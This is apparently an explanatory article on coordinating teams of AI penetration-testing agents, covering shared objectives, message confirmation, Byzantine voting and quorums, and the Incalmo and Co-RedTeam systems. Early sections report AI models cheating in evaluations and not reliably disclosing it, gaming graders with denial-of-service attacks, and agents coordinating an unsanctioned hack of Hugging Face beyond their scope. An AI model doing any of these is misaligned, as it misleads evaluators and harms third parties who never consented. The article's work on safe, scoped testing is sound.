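# Shared objectives, confirmed messages and agreement rules in teams of AI red-team agents

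## What a team of testing agents is and why it needs coordination

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as a group of people authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The team helps improve the organisation's defences by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and which of the defenders' measures work. The systems and actions that the people running the test have permitted are called the *scope*. An attack outside the scope is an ordinary intrusion, whatever the intention.

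The term "red teaming" now also covers tests of AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, but notes that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised practice that grew out of security red teaming, and therefore argues that testers should test the whole system in which a model runs, based on an explicit description of who would attack it and how. The *target* of a test may thus be software, a network or an AI model.

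AI agents now do some of this work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) uses "agent-based red-teaming" to mean coordinated AI agents that explore a security system, each handling a different part of the assessment. Such an agent is a *testing agent*, and a weakness it reports is a *finding*. A finding is *valid* if an independent check reproduces it.

Red teaming a multi-agent system is different from red teaming with a team of agents, though the literature uses nearly the same words for both. In *MASTRIKE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built targets out of many agents, including a simulated finance workflow with an orchestrator, group coordinators and specialists. A single red-teaming agent attacked these targets by generating coordinated manipulations for several of a target's agents at once. In a team of testing agents, several agents do the attacking,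 and the target can be a plain web server.

### Agents, tools and the test environment

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and by itself produces only text. An agent is such a model with software around it. This software turns the model's output into actions, returns the results as new input, gives access to tools and manages memory (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Many agents run in a loop in which the model writes a plan, calls a tool, receives the result and writes the next step. In penetration testing, the branch of red teaming that tries to break into a network or application, the tools include shell commands and interfaces to other programs. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent there has to handle very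 different kinds of tool output, keep its strategy coherent over many steps and decide when to switch from one *attack path* to another. An attack path is a sequence of steps that might compromise the target.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at one time. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the AI company Anthropic's description of a research system with a limit of 200,000 tokens, or word fragments. Its lead agent saved the plan to a separate memory because the system truncated anything beyond that limit. Problems can start well before the limit is reached. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may "forget" earlier instructions or lose track of the overall objective as the window fills. A testing agent's scope is usually one of those earlier instructions, which is a good reason to store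 it outside the context window as well.

An agent's commands need somewhere safe to run. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a *sandbox* as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. The model runs outside the sandbox, and the institute's software passes its commands in. The institute classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model can use, whether it could escape to the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strict on one axis and loose on another, so readers who know only that some agents "were in a sandbox" know little about how isolated those agents were.

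The people running a test add a scorer, a budget and a reset to the target and the sandbox. In *Inspect*, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, the *scorer* grades the final output by comparing text, asking another model or applying a custom rule. The *budget* caps the effort; UK AISI lets testers set a maximum number of messages, tokens or elapsed seconds for each task. The *reset* returns the environment to its starting state between runs, which Xu and colleagues designed their simulated tools to allow. Without a reset, the second run starts with whatever the first one left behind, such as a changed password, and the two runs no longer measure the same thing. With a team of agents, the reset must also clear old messages.

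Scorers are easy to fool. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, distinguishes *solution contamination*, where a model obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it exploits a gap in the scoring to score highly without doing the intended task. In the center's logs, some models crashed servers with generic denial-of-service attacks on tasks that called for exploiting a particular vulnerability. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute defines cheating broadly, to include any action "out of scope for the task" that serves as a shortcut to the goal (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Every model it tested tried to cheat in this sense, and the models did not reliably report it when asked.

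Two of the behaviours that worry people about teams, cheating and leaving the scope, already occur with one agent. Sabotaging other agents requires more than one, as does wasting shared resources, at least in the sense of leaving too little for others. In the rest of the discussion, *unwanted behaviour* refers to these four behaviours.

### Why several agents, and at what cost

The simplest reason to use a team is that its agents can search in parallel. A target may offer hundreds of places to look, and a single agent checks them one at a time. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, and that the advantage was greatest on questions with many independent directions. This figure should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from web research with models that have since been replaced, and Anthropic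 attributed the gain mainly to the team using more tokens. A single agent given more tokens might have achieved some of it.

Limited context is a better argument for using a team, since money alone does not remove the limit. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers 36 general-purpose systems, describes teams as an answer to "context degradation". Each agent takes one role in one phase of the attack and keeps only the material for that phase in its context window. A *planner* often divides the work and assigns it to these specialists. Reid and colleagues compare this layout with a swarm, in which agents exchange messages freely and none is in charge. In their view, a planner's mistakes reach every agent below it, because those agents generally cannot see the whole task, while a swarm is prone to groupthink.

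Adding agents does not always improve testing. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration-testing frameworks, found that some multi-agent designs performed poorly, and lists overhead and conflicts between agents as possible drawbacks. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of early versions of its multi-agent system, which started 50 subagents for simple queries and had agents "distracting each other with excessive updates". Anthropic also found that agents without detailed task descriptions "duplicate work" and "leave gaps", a finding highlighted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*.

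The usual remedy for duplicated work is a *shared record*, a store that all the agents can read and post results to. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* credits one framework's structured record of tasks and key findings with largely avoiding repetitive planning. But a shared record also spreads mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent typically accepts another agent's faulty output and builds on it, and the next agent builds on the result. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of agents that sort security alerts, cites earlier experiments in which agents conformed to answers already given and an early error spread through the shared state. Those experiments tested general reasoning and coordination rather than attacks on a target, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to them. Designers therefore have to decide what goes into the record and in what condition,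 rather than simply share more.

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) observes that splitting the work among specialists creates new trust boundaries, because each agent now acts on what others send it. Agents working together can end up acting outside their authorized scope, and this has already happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

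### Four agents and a web shop

An invented example shows how these problems differ. A company runs four testing agents, A, B, C and D, on a copy of its web shop. The scope is the shop's server and database. All four agents post to a shared record.

Agents A and B both probe the login page. Agent C wrongly reports that the checkout page exposes customers' addresses, when the addresses are sample data that the page shows to every visitor. Agent D finds a link from the stock page to a supplier's ordering system and plans to examine that system next.

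The duplication at the login page wastes budget, and if A's attempts lock the test account, B may also record the lock as a defect of the shop. The team first needs a *common objective*, meaning one goal, with its limits and stopping conditions, by which the whole team is judged. For the shop, the objective might be to find as many distinct valid weaknesses as possible, touch nothing beyond the server and the database, release any account or machine after use, and stop when the budget runs out or a person intervenes. If the scorer instead credited each agent with its own count of findings, B would lose nothing by repeating A's work, and A would gain by keeping its discoveries to itself. Reid and colleagues describe such "mixed motive" failures even among agents in one organisation. A common objective does not divide up the pages, so A also has to announce that it is working on the login page,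 and the announcement has to reach B in time.

Agent C's report poses a different problem because its finding would be wrong even if every agent shared the goal and received the message promptly. The team needs a *confirmed message*, one whose receipt, sender or content somebody has checked. In this case, somebody must check the content. The team also needs an *agreement rule*, a procedure for turning several agents' views into one decision, to settle whether the finding enters the final report. The rule might be a vote, a veto or a ruling by an *arbiter*, an agent or program separate from those that made the findings.

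The common objective determines whether the agents may test the supplier's system, because it includes the limits of the test. An agreement rule can help enforce those limits, for example by letting any agent veto a doubtful step, but it cannot extend them. Even if all four agents voted to follow the link, the supplier would still not have consented to a test. Only the people running the test can change its scope, and only with the supplier's permission.

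*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, suggests testing whether a failure comes from teamwork by removing the interaction and seeing whether the failure remains. Agent C would still misread the checkout page if it worked alone, so that error is inherited from the single agent. However, the error would no longer spread to A, B and D. The test doesn't apply to collusion or vote rigging, since neither can exist without several participants.

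A shared goal also carries a risk. If the goal is only a high score, four agents with a good shared record can cheat more effectively than one, so the limits and the scoring deserve at least as much care as the sharing.

### What a confirmed message confirms

The word "confirmed" can be misleading. Suppose Agent C sends Agent A its report about the checkout page, and A returns a receipt. The receipt shows that the message arrived, but not whether it is true. Unless the system also authenticates senders, the receipt also provides little evidence of where the message came from.

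The sender matters because a testing agent spends its time reading text from the target. A page of the shop could contain a sentence that looks like a note from a colleague, and if A copies it into the shared record, the others can't tell that it came from the shop. A signature or a login that the surrounding software controls can establish that C's account posted a message, but C's report about the addresses can arrive intact, under C's genuine signature, and still be false. To confirm the content, something other than C has to repeat the observation, preferably after a reset, and compare the result with what the shop is supposed to do. A second look at the page would not be enough, because the addresses really are on it and C was wrong about what they were.

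Yang and colleagues note that information that matters for security can get lost as agents pass messages on. They ask whether the sender's identity, the origin of the information and the purpose of the task stay clear at each transfer. For example, agent D might write that the supplier's system looks promising but may be out of scope. A planner shortens this to "examine supplier system" and assigns it to B. The instruction B receives does come from the planner, but it omits the doubt about scope. Even accurate reports can mislead when they are combined badly; the survey cites work in which individually truthful messages led a group to a false belief.

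### Agreement and correctness

Agents agree when they all return the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. An agreement rule can lead agents to agree on almost any verdict. How much it helps them reach the right one depends mostly on whether they make errors independently.

Suppose that A, B and D each review C's finding, that each has a 20% chance of a wrong verdict, and that the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

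3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The vote has roughly halved the error rate. But suppose the three agents run on the same model, read the same misleading page and always err together. The majority is then wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single reviewer, and its wrong verdicts look more convincing because they are unanimous. Real teams will fall somewhere between these cases. Reid and colleagues accept that voting can correct individual errors, but they warn of correlated failures among agents built on similar models, and of agents that reinforce one another's mistakes instead of judging independently. Yang and colleagues conclude that agreement alone "does not establish independent support."

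The outcome therefore depends on what the reviewers see before they vote, as well as on how their votes are counted. If B reads A's verdict first, B's own verdict may mostly repeat it. When a finding can be reproduced with reasonable effort, reproducing it is better than any vote. Votes make more sense for decisions that no test can settle in advance, such as which attack path should get the remaining budget.

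### Where the three requirements come from

Shared objectives, confirmed messages and agreement rules come from fields that have had little to do with one another, and no published standard combines them. Game theory and multi-agent learning study what happens when participants have the same or different goals. Cryptography and distributed computing supply authentication, voting among unreliable machines, and proofs of what these methods can and cannot guarantee. Work on cheating comes from people who evaluate AI models. Schroeder de Witt complains that each field covers only fragments of the problem. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues wrote about the governance of such systems and found "emerging principles but no established standards".

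Results do not automatically transfer between these fields. Machines in traditional distributed systems mostly exchange messages in rigidly defined formats, and a working machine does what its program prescribes. Language-model agents write free text, which the recipient can misread, and the same agent can act differently under identical conditions. Schroeder de Witt lists the trade-off between security and performance in systems with such free communication as still unknown.

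## The two generals and the Byzantine generals: what confirmation and voting can guarantee

Distributed computing has two standard problems about acting together. In the two generals problem, everyone is honest but messages can get lost. In the Byzantine generals problem, messages arrive but some participants lie. The designer of a testing team can use proofs about both problems to work out what receipts, signatures and votes can achieve and when more messages won't help.

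### Two generals and a messenger

Jim Gray introduced the two generals problem, or coordinated attack problem, in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

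Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. General B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the enemy caught the messenger, in which case A will stay in camp. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but whoever sends the last message is always unsure whether it arrived.

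Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. They use induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack and rely on the requirement that whenever one general attacks, so does the other.

1. With no delivered messages, a joint attack is impossible, because B has never heard of the plan.
2. Suppose that k delivered messages are not enough, but that some procedure works with k + 1.
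3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it got lost.
4. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other general must then attack even if he never receives that message.
5. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages would have been enough. This contradicts step 2.

The proof applies even when every messenger gets through, because each general also has to allow for cases where one doesn't. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that under any correct procedure, neither general ever attacks.

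### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain this result in terms of levels of knowledge. At the lowest of these levels, everyone in a group knows some fact. One level up, everyone knows that everyone knows it. The fact is *common knowledge* if this continues through every level without end. If Eφ means that everyone knows the fact φ, and E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, then common knowledge is

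Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

If the generals are guaranteed to attack together, then when they attack, the attack is common knowledge between them, meaning that both know about it, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge, so no finite number of messages can make the attack common knowledge.

These levels also matter in less artificial situations. Halpern and Moses describe a puzzle in which several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which they can all see already, and then keeps asking whether anyone can prove that they are muddy, until eventually the muddy children can. If he had told each child privately, they could not have worked it out, because no child would have known what the others had heard.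 A planner that messages four testing agents separately about a change of scope is like a father who tells each child privately. Each agent can obey the change, but none can count on the others having received it.

A shared record doesn't fully solve this for testing agents. Halpern and Moses note that if processors share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents, all the levels of knowledge become equivalent. Testing agents don't quite meet that condition, because each agent reads the record at its own time and then works from a copy in its context window. A therefore can't tell whether B has read the latest entry. The record could log who has read what, but those log entries are receipts, and A couldn't tell whether B had seen them.

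Much of what a testing team gains from sharing does not require common knowledge. Halpern and Moses say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. In the web shop, agent C knows that the checkout page shows certain addresses, and agent B may have seen the same addresses in a file of sample data. Neither knows that C's finding is false, although together they have enough information to find out. If both post what they saw, any agent that reads both entries can correct the error.

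### Accepting a small risk

Certainty is impossible over a lossy channel, but the risk can be small. Suppose that each copy of an order gets lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. General A sends three copies and attacks without waiting for a reply. B misses the order only if all three copies fail:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

A therefore attacks alone one time in a thousand. Asking for a receipt instead of sending several copies helps little. If A sends one copy, B attacks on receiving it, and A attacks only on getting a receipt, then B attacks alone whenever the order arrives but the receipt doesn't. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, barely below the 0.1 for a single order with no receipt, and B, not A, now runs the risk. Receipts still save messages, because a sender who gets one can stop sending copies.

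Recipients have to recognise duplicate messages, or a testing agent might reset a database three times. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) describe a system that keeps several copies of a service consistent. Each request carries a timestamp, which the machines use to ensure they execute it only once.

The figure of 0.001 also holds only if the losses are independent. If the whole link is down 2% of the time, three copies sent in quick succession will all fail at least 2% of the time, twenty times the calculated risk. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* cautions that the probability of loss is often hard to characterise in the situations the problem was meant to capture. Sending the copies at different times or over different channels makes the calculation more believable.

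### Participants that lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers generals whose messages arrive reliably, but some of whom may be traitors. A traitor can send different messages to different generals. The generals stand for computers, and a traitor is any component that behaves arbitrarily, whether from malice or malfunction. By this definition, a testing agent that misreads a page and reports the wrong thing in good faith is also a traitor.

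In the problem Lamport and colleagues pose, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Three participants can't meet these conditions if one of them may lie. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may have lied and sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A lying commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

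Adding a fourth participant makes the problem solvable. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he has received, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two correct orders and one false one. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so they have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

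In general, tolerating f liars with unsigned messages takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the fact that three generals cannot tolerate one liar. If 3f generals could tolerate f liars, then three generals could each simulate f of them. A single liar among the three would control only f of the simulated generals, so the three could tolerate that liar, which contradicts the earlier result.

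Castro and Liskov give a different argument for the same number, which applies when messages may take arbitrarily long. A team of n has to be able to decide after hearing from n − f members, because the f liars may never answer. But the silent members may be honest and merely slow, in which case all f liars are among those who answered. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones:

(n − f) − f > f, and therefore n > 3f

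With seven participants and two possible liars, Lamport and colleagues' procedure requires 156 messages to share one participant's value. The commander sends 6, the lieutenants relay them in 30 more, and a further round of relaying takes 120. Sharing all seven participants' values takes 1,092. A conventional program can handle this easily, but a language-model agent would fill its context window with relayed votes and might not follow the procedure. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), prompted agents failed to agree even within the 3f + 1 bound until a program filtered the values they received. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), prompted agents stalled with no liars present. The agents' software should therefore run any agreement procedure, and the agents should supply only their verdicts.

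### What signatures change

Three participants fail because Lieutenant 1 can't check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. Signatures that nobody can forge solve this. If the lieutenants exchange their signed orders, both see that the commander signed "attack" and "retreat", so both know that he lied. They then apply the same fixed rule to the same pair of orders, such as retreating whenever orders conflict. With signatures, the procedure of Lamport and colleagues works for any number of liars.

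It assumes a known limit on how long messages take. Without one, Castro and Liskov's argument applies and the team again needs 3f + 1 members, even with signed messages, because a signature doesn't show whether a silent member is slow or is withholding an answer.

Tolerating "any number of liars" also means only that the honest participants all act on the same order. If seven agents sign and send their verdicts on a finding and four of them lie, the signatures ensure that the honest agents all count the same seven verdicts, but the four liars still outvote the three honest agents.

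Anyone who has seen a signed message can also send it again, so Lamport and colleagues attach sequence numbers to make each message unique. Likewise, a signed approval to reset the shop's database should cover one specific reset. Otherwise an agent could reuse Monday's approval on Tuesday, while a colleague is running a test.

### Quorums

A *quorum* is a group of participants large enough for its agreement to count as the decision of the whole. Suppose that seven reviewers decide on risky steps and that up to two of them may lie. A quorum of five is the largest that can still form if both liars refuse to answer. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least

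5 + 5 − 7 = 3

members. At most two of these are liars, so at least one honest reviewer belongs to both groups. Since an honest reviewer won't approve two contradictory decisions, the team can't approve both wiping the database and preserving it as evidence.

A simple majority of four would not give this protection if the agents send their votes to one another. Two groups of four may share only one member. If that member tells one group it votes for the wipe and tells the other it votes against, both decisions get four votes.

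An agent that only has to learn the outcome needs fewer replies. Three matching reports are enough because at most two reviewers lie, so at least one of the three is honest. Clients in Castro and Liskov's system wait for f + 1 matching replies for the same reason.

More servers are needed when readers can't verify what they receive. Malkhi and Reiter show in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* that, if up to f servers may lie, more than 3f servers suffice for signed data, since a single honest server in the overlap between two quorums can pass on the latest signed version. With unsigned data, the reader can trust a value only if more servers report it than could be lying, which takes more than 4f servers. To tolerate two liars, a team therefore needs at least nine reviewers, with quorums of seven. Two such quorums share at least five members, at least three of them honest.

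Malkhi and Reiter also point out that a faulty server can suppress a signed update, such as the revocation of a compromised key, even though it can't alter one. A testing team has the same problem with a stop order. If agent A asks only one colleague whether an approval still stands, it may get a correctly signed approval that the testers have already withdrawn.

### Deadlines and the impossibility result

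The procedures of Lamport and colleagues assume that a recipient can detect a missing message. In practice, the recipient uses a *timeout*, a deadline after which it stops waiting. A timeout is reliable only if there is a maximum time for producing and delivering a message and the participants' clocks stay roughly synchronised. Testing agents rarely have such a maximum, because an agent may be waiting for a long scan, a slow target or the company that supplies its model.

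In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that participants ever settle on a yes or a no if messages can take any length of time, there are no synchronised clocks, and nobody can tell a stopped participant from a slow one. This holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once, nobody lies, and at most one participant stops working.

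Fischer and colleagues begin the proof by showing that every procedure has a starting situation in which both outcomes are possible. They then show that whenever both outcomes are possible, the message that has waited longest can be delivered, perhaps after some others, in a way that keeps both possible. Repeating this step forever delivers every message without producing a decision.

Such a run takes extraordinarily bad luck with timing. Fischer and colleagues say their result does not rule out practical solutions, which can make assumptions about timing or accept a decision that comes with probability 1 instead of with certainty. Castro and Liskov's system relies on timing only for progress, so however slow the network gets, the honest machines may have to wait but never reach conflicting results. Testing teams should copy this, so that a late message can delay a risky step but can't authorise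 one.

### What a timeout should mean

When a deadline passes without an answer, a team of testing agents knows only that none arrived in time. The silent agent may have crashed, may be busy, or may have sent an answer that got lost. What the team should do next depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If agent A has claimed the login page and gone silent, agent B can take over after ten minutes. If A turns out to be still running, the two will have duplicated some work.

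It would be worse if A held the right to reset the database, because A might resume and erase B's work. A good precaution is to give each claim a number that increases with every new holder, and to have the software that runs the commands reject any command with an old number. Castro and Liskov's machines similarly number each leader's term and, when ordering requests, accept only messages from the current term.

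Timeouts should not change who has a vote. Castro and Liskov criticise earlier systems that excluded slow members, because an attacker could delay honest machines until the group excluded them. Delaying a machine is generally easier than taking control of it. In a testing team, a slow target could accidentally have the same effect by delaying the agents that work on it until they lose their votes. If the quorum is five out of seven, it should remain five when only four agents have replied.

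Treating silence as consent is riskier than it looks. Suppose that agents may veto a proposal within some period, that B would object to this one and answers at once, and that each message gets lost with probability 0.1. The team hears the objection only if the proposal reaches B and the veto gets back:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

So 19% of the time, the team goes ahead even though an honest and attentive colleague objected. Slow agents make this worse, especially if the veto window is as short as the 40 seconds that agents used in the Hugging Face incident. If the rule requires explicit approval instead, the same lost messages cause only delay. Lamport and colleagues handle missing orders this way, by having a lieutenant who hears nothing retreat.

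### Which decisions need a quorum

Ordinary search doesn't need a quorum. If agents had to collect approvals before opening each page of the shop, voting would take more effort than the duplicated work it could prevent. A claim in the shared record is enough, even if some agents read it late. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge, in which a group comes to know something eventually or within a fixed time. Many systems can achieve these forms even though they can't achieve full common knowledge.

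A quorum is worth the wait when a step is irreversible or close to the edge of the scope. The four agents testing the web shop can tolerate one faulty agent with a quorum of three. Before any of them deletes the customer table, three agents should explicitly approve that particular deletion. When agent D finds the link to the supplier's system, three agents can agree that it probably leads out of scope, but the decision then goes to the people running the test.

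Any single agent should be able to pause such a step. This lets a faulty agent obstruct the others, so a person or an arbiter should rule on the objection. If the pause expired after a set time, silence would again count as consent.

Most testing teams also have a server that the testers control, which the generals lacked. If this server stores the claims, accepts one vote per agent and publishes the result, a liar can no longer tell different agents different things. Five reviewers can then tolerate two liars, with three votes enough to approve a step, and nobody has to relay votes. All decisions stop if the server fails, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft but is usually acceptable in a security test.

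### Where the analogy breaks down

All these guarantees assume that at most f participants are faulty. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, and to make this plausible they recommend giving each machine its own software, administrator and password. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (2015)*, a blog post about their paper, quotes their admission that the method "cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas".

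Copies of one language model come close to this worst case because they tend to make the same mistakes. A team of seven copies can go from no faulty reviewers to seven at once, and a guarantee that assumes at most two faulty reviewers then no longer applies.

Listing the sets of servers that may fail together, as Malkhi and Reiter do, is better than assuming that any f servers may fail. A quorum system for signed data exists only if no three of these sets cover all the servers. Suppose five of the seven reviewers run on one model, one on a second and one on a third, and any of these models may fail as a whole. Three sets then cover the team, so no choice of quorums can protect it even against the failure of a single model. Four reviewers on four different models would be better than these seven, because no three models would cover the team.

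Different models may still share mistakes. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (2020)*, another blog post on Castro and Liskov's work, points out that programmers who write separate versions of the same software often make similar errors in the same tricky places. Models trained on much the same text may well do this too, so a designer should measure how often their errors coincide before relying on a quorum.

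Agreement also doesn't limit what the participants agree to do. Lamport and colleagues want to keep a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they don't define a bad plan, because that would be hard to formalise. Their conditions require only that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. If all seven reviewers approve an attack on the supplier's system, they have met these conditions and have more than a quorum. The scope therefore needs enforcement that no vote can change, such as a network rule that blocks the supplier's address.

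## Incalmo and Co-RedTeam: penetration-testing teams led by a planner

In 2024, Fang and colleagues built an early team of testing agents with a planner and specialists. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of that work as one of the studies in which a planner with specialised subagents outperformed a single agent. A team can also do without a planner, as the 45 agents in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities did.

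A planner largely settles who does what, but a false report from a specialist can still mislead the whole team. Two later systems limit this risk. Incalmo restricts what the planner can ask for and uses conventional programs to carry out its requests. Co-RedTeam lets language-model agents write their own commands, but tests each suspected vulnerability by running the attack in an isolated environment.

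### Five tasks instead of a command line

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whole company networks, where an attacker usually has to take over one computer, or *host*, to reach the next. Their main example is the 2017 Equifax breach. The attackers got in through two web servers, found unencrypted login details on one of them, used these to enter the database servers, and copied data from 48 databases.

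Language models with a command line did badly at this. In the best such system that Singer and colleagues tried, 47% to 90% of the tasks were irrelevant to the solution, depending on the model and the network. The system also got 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks wrong. In one run, 108 commands left 54,000 tokens in the model's context, and one of them returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

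Incalmo therefore gives its planner no command line. The planner can request five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges on a host, search a host for information, and copy data out. It writes a short Python function that returns either a list of tasks or a list of questions about the network. A separate task agent carries out each kind of task. In the standard version these task agents are conventional programs, so the planner is the only language model in the team.

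Three services support the planner and the task agents. A structured database stores a shared record of the network. An attack graph uses this record to list possible attack paths to a given host. A control server maintains the connections to hosts the team has already taken over and passes commands to them.

### One task from request to confirmed result

Singer and colleagues describe a run on a copy of the Equifax network with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 as the planner. One task in the run was a search for information, which went roughly as follows.

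1. The planner knows from an earlier result that the team controls a web server. It writes a function that requests a search of this server. The request names the task and the host but contains no commands for the server.
2. Incalmo runs the function, obtains the list of tasks, and passes the search to the task agent responsible.
3. The task agent sends its commands through the control server and gets the output back.
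4. A parser turns the output into entries in the shared record. In this run, the search turned up login details.
5. The task agent returns its results, or an error, to the planner.
6. The planner requests a move to the database servers, and the agent for that task uses the login details. They work.

The reply in step 5 confirms that the search ran and gives the planner the result. Entries in the record come from tool output, so the planner's guesses don't enter it as facts about the network. But nobody confirms that the login details work until step 6. Before that, the team knows only that a file contains them, and they might be out of date or planted as bait. A record should keep these two states apart, for example by marking the details as "found" and later as "used successfully".

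A record also has to include where each observation was made. Incalmo failed on three test networks that required one scan from outside and another from inside. Singer and colleagues suspect that the planner did not understand that scans from different places can give different results. An entry such as "no database server found" can be accurate and still mislead readers if it omits where the agent scanned from.

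A good record helps only if the planner consults it. In one trial with a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, Incalmo took over all 15 outward-facing web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes. In many other trials, the planner could have queried the attack graph for further paths but didn't.

### Incalmo's results and what they depend on

The main test used 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. The goal was to copy key files in 10 of them and gain full control of key hosts in the other 30. All vulnerabilities were publicly known, and nobody defended the networks. Incalmo and the best command-line system both ran on Sonnet 4, and each had five attempts of up to 75 minutes per network. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and the command-line system on 3.

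This measure is lenient, because reaching one critical file or host in one of five attempts counts as success. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. It reached every critical file or host on only 9 networks, even with all five attempts combined. A company that wants to know all the ways into its network would care more about the last figure.

Singer and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, on 10 of the networks and with 10 models as planners. The full version succeeded on 6 to 9 networks, depending on the model. When the planner chose among 19 low-level actions instead of the five tasks, no model succeeded on any network. With the five tasks but without the record and the attack graph, the planner succeeded on one to five fewer networks than the full version. The fixed tasks thus mattered more than the record and graph, and the choice of model made comparatively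 little difference.

In a further experiment on three networks, Singer and colleagues tried replacing the conventional task agents with agents running on Sonnet 3.5, the model that also served as the planner. The team failed on every network when they replaced all five agents, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the agent for moving between hosts. Language-model agents also showed promise at scanning, gaining privileges and copying data.

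Errors that accumulate along a chain would explain this pattern. The Equifax run needs at least five tasks in a row: scan, move, search, move, copy. Suppose that a language-model agent completes any task with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that nobody retries. The whole chain then works with probability

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

If only the search agent is unreliable, the figure is 0.7. Real planners retry, and the experiment limited each language-model agent to 10 exchanges per task, which may also have hurt their performance. Still, a designer who has a reliable program for a task should use it, and use language-model agents only for tasks that no program can do.

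### Co-RedTeam: testing a claim by running it

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents for testing software whose source code they can read. An analysis agent first drafts a list of possible vulnerabilities. For each one, it must show where untrusted input enters the program, where that input does harm, and why the existing protection fails. A critique agent then approves the draft, rejects it or sends it back, for up to three rounds. Neither agent has run anything at this stage, so the vulnerabilities in an approved draft are still untested.

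The second stage tries to reproduce the vulnerability. Suppose the draft claims that the web shop's checkout page shows one customer's address to another customer. Four agents now exchange messages in a loop:

- The planner receives the draft, the current plan, a log of earlier commands and the latest result. It updates the plan and proposes one command, along with its purpose and expected outcome. Here it might propose entering an address as one customer and opening the page as another, and expect to see that address.
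- The validation agent receives the proposal before anything runs. It checks whether the command is well formed, matches its stated purpose and refers to files that exist. It returns a yes or no with reasons, and the planner has to fix whatever it rejects.
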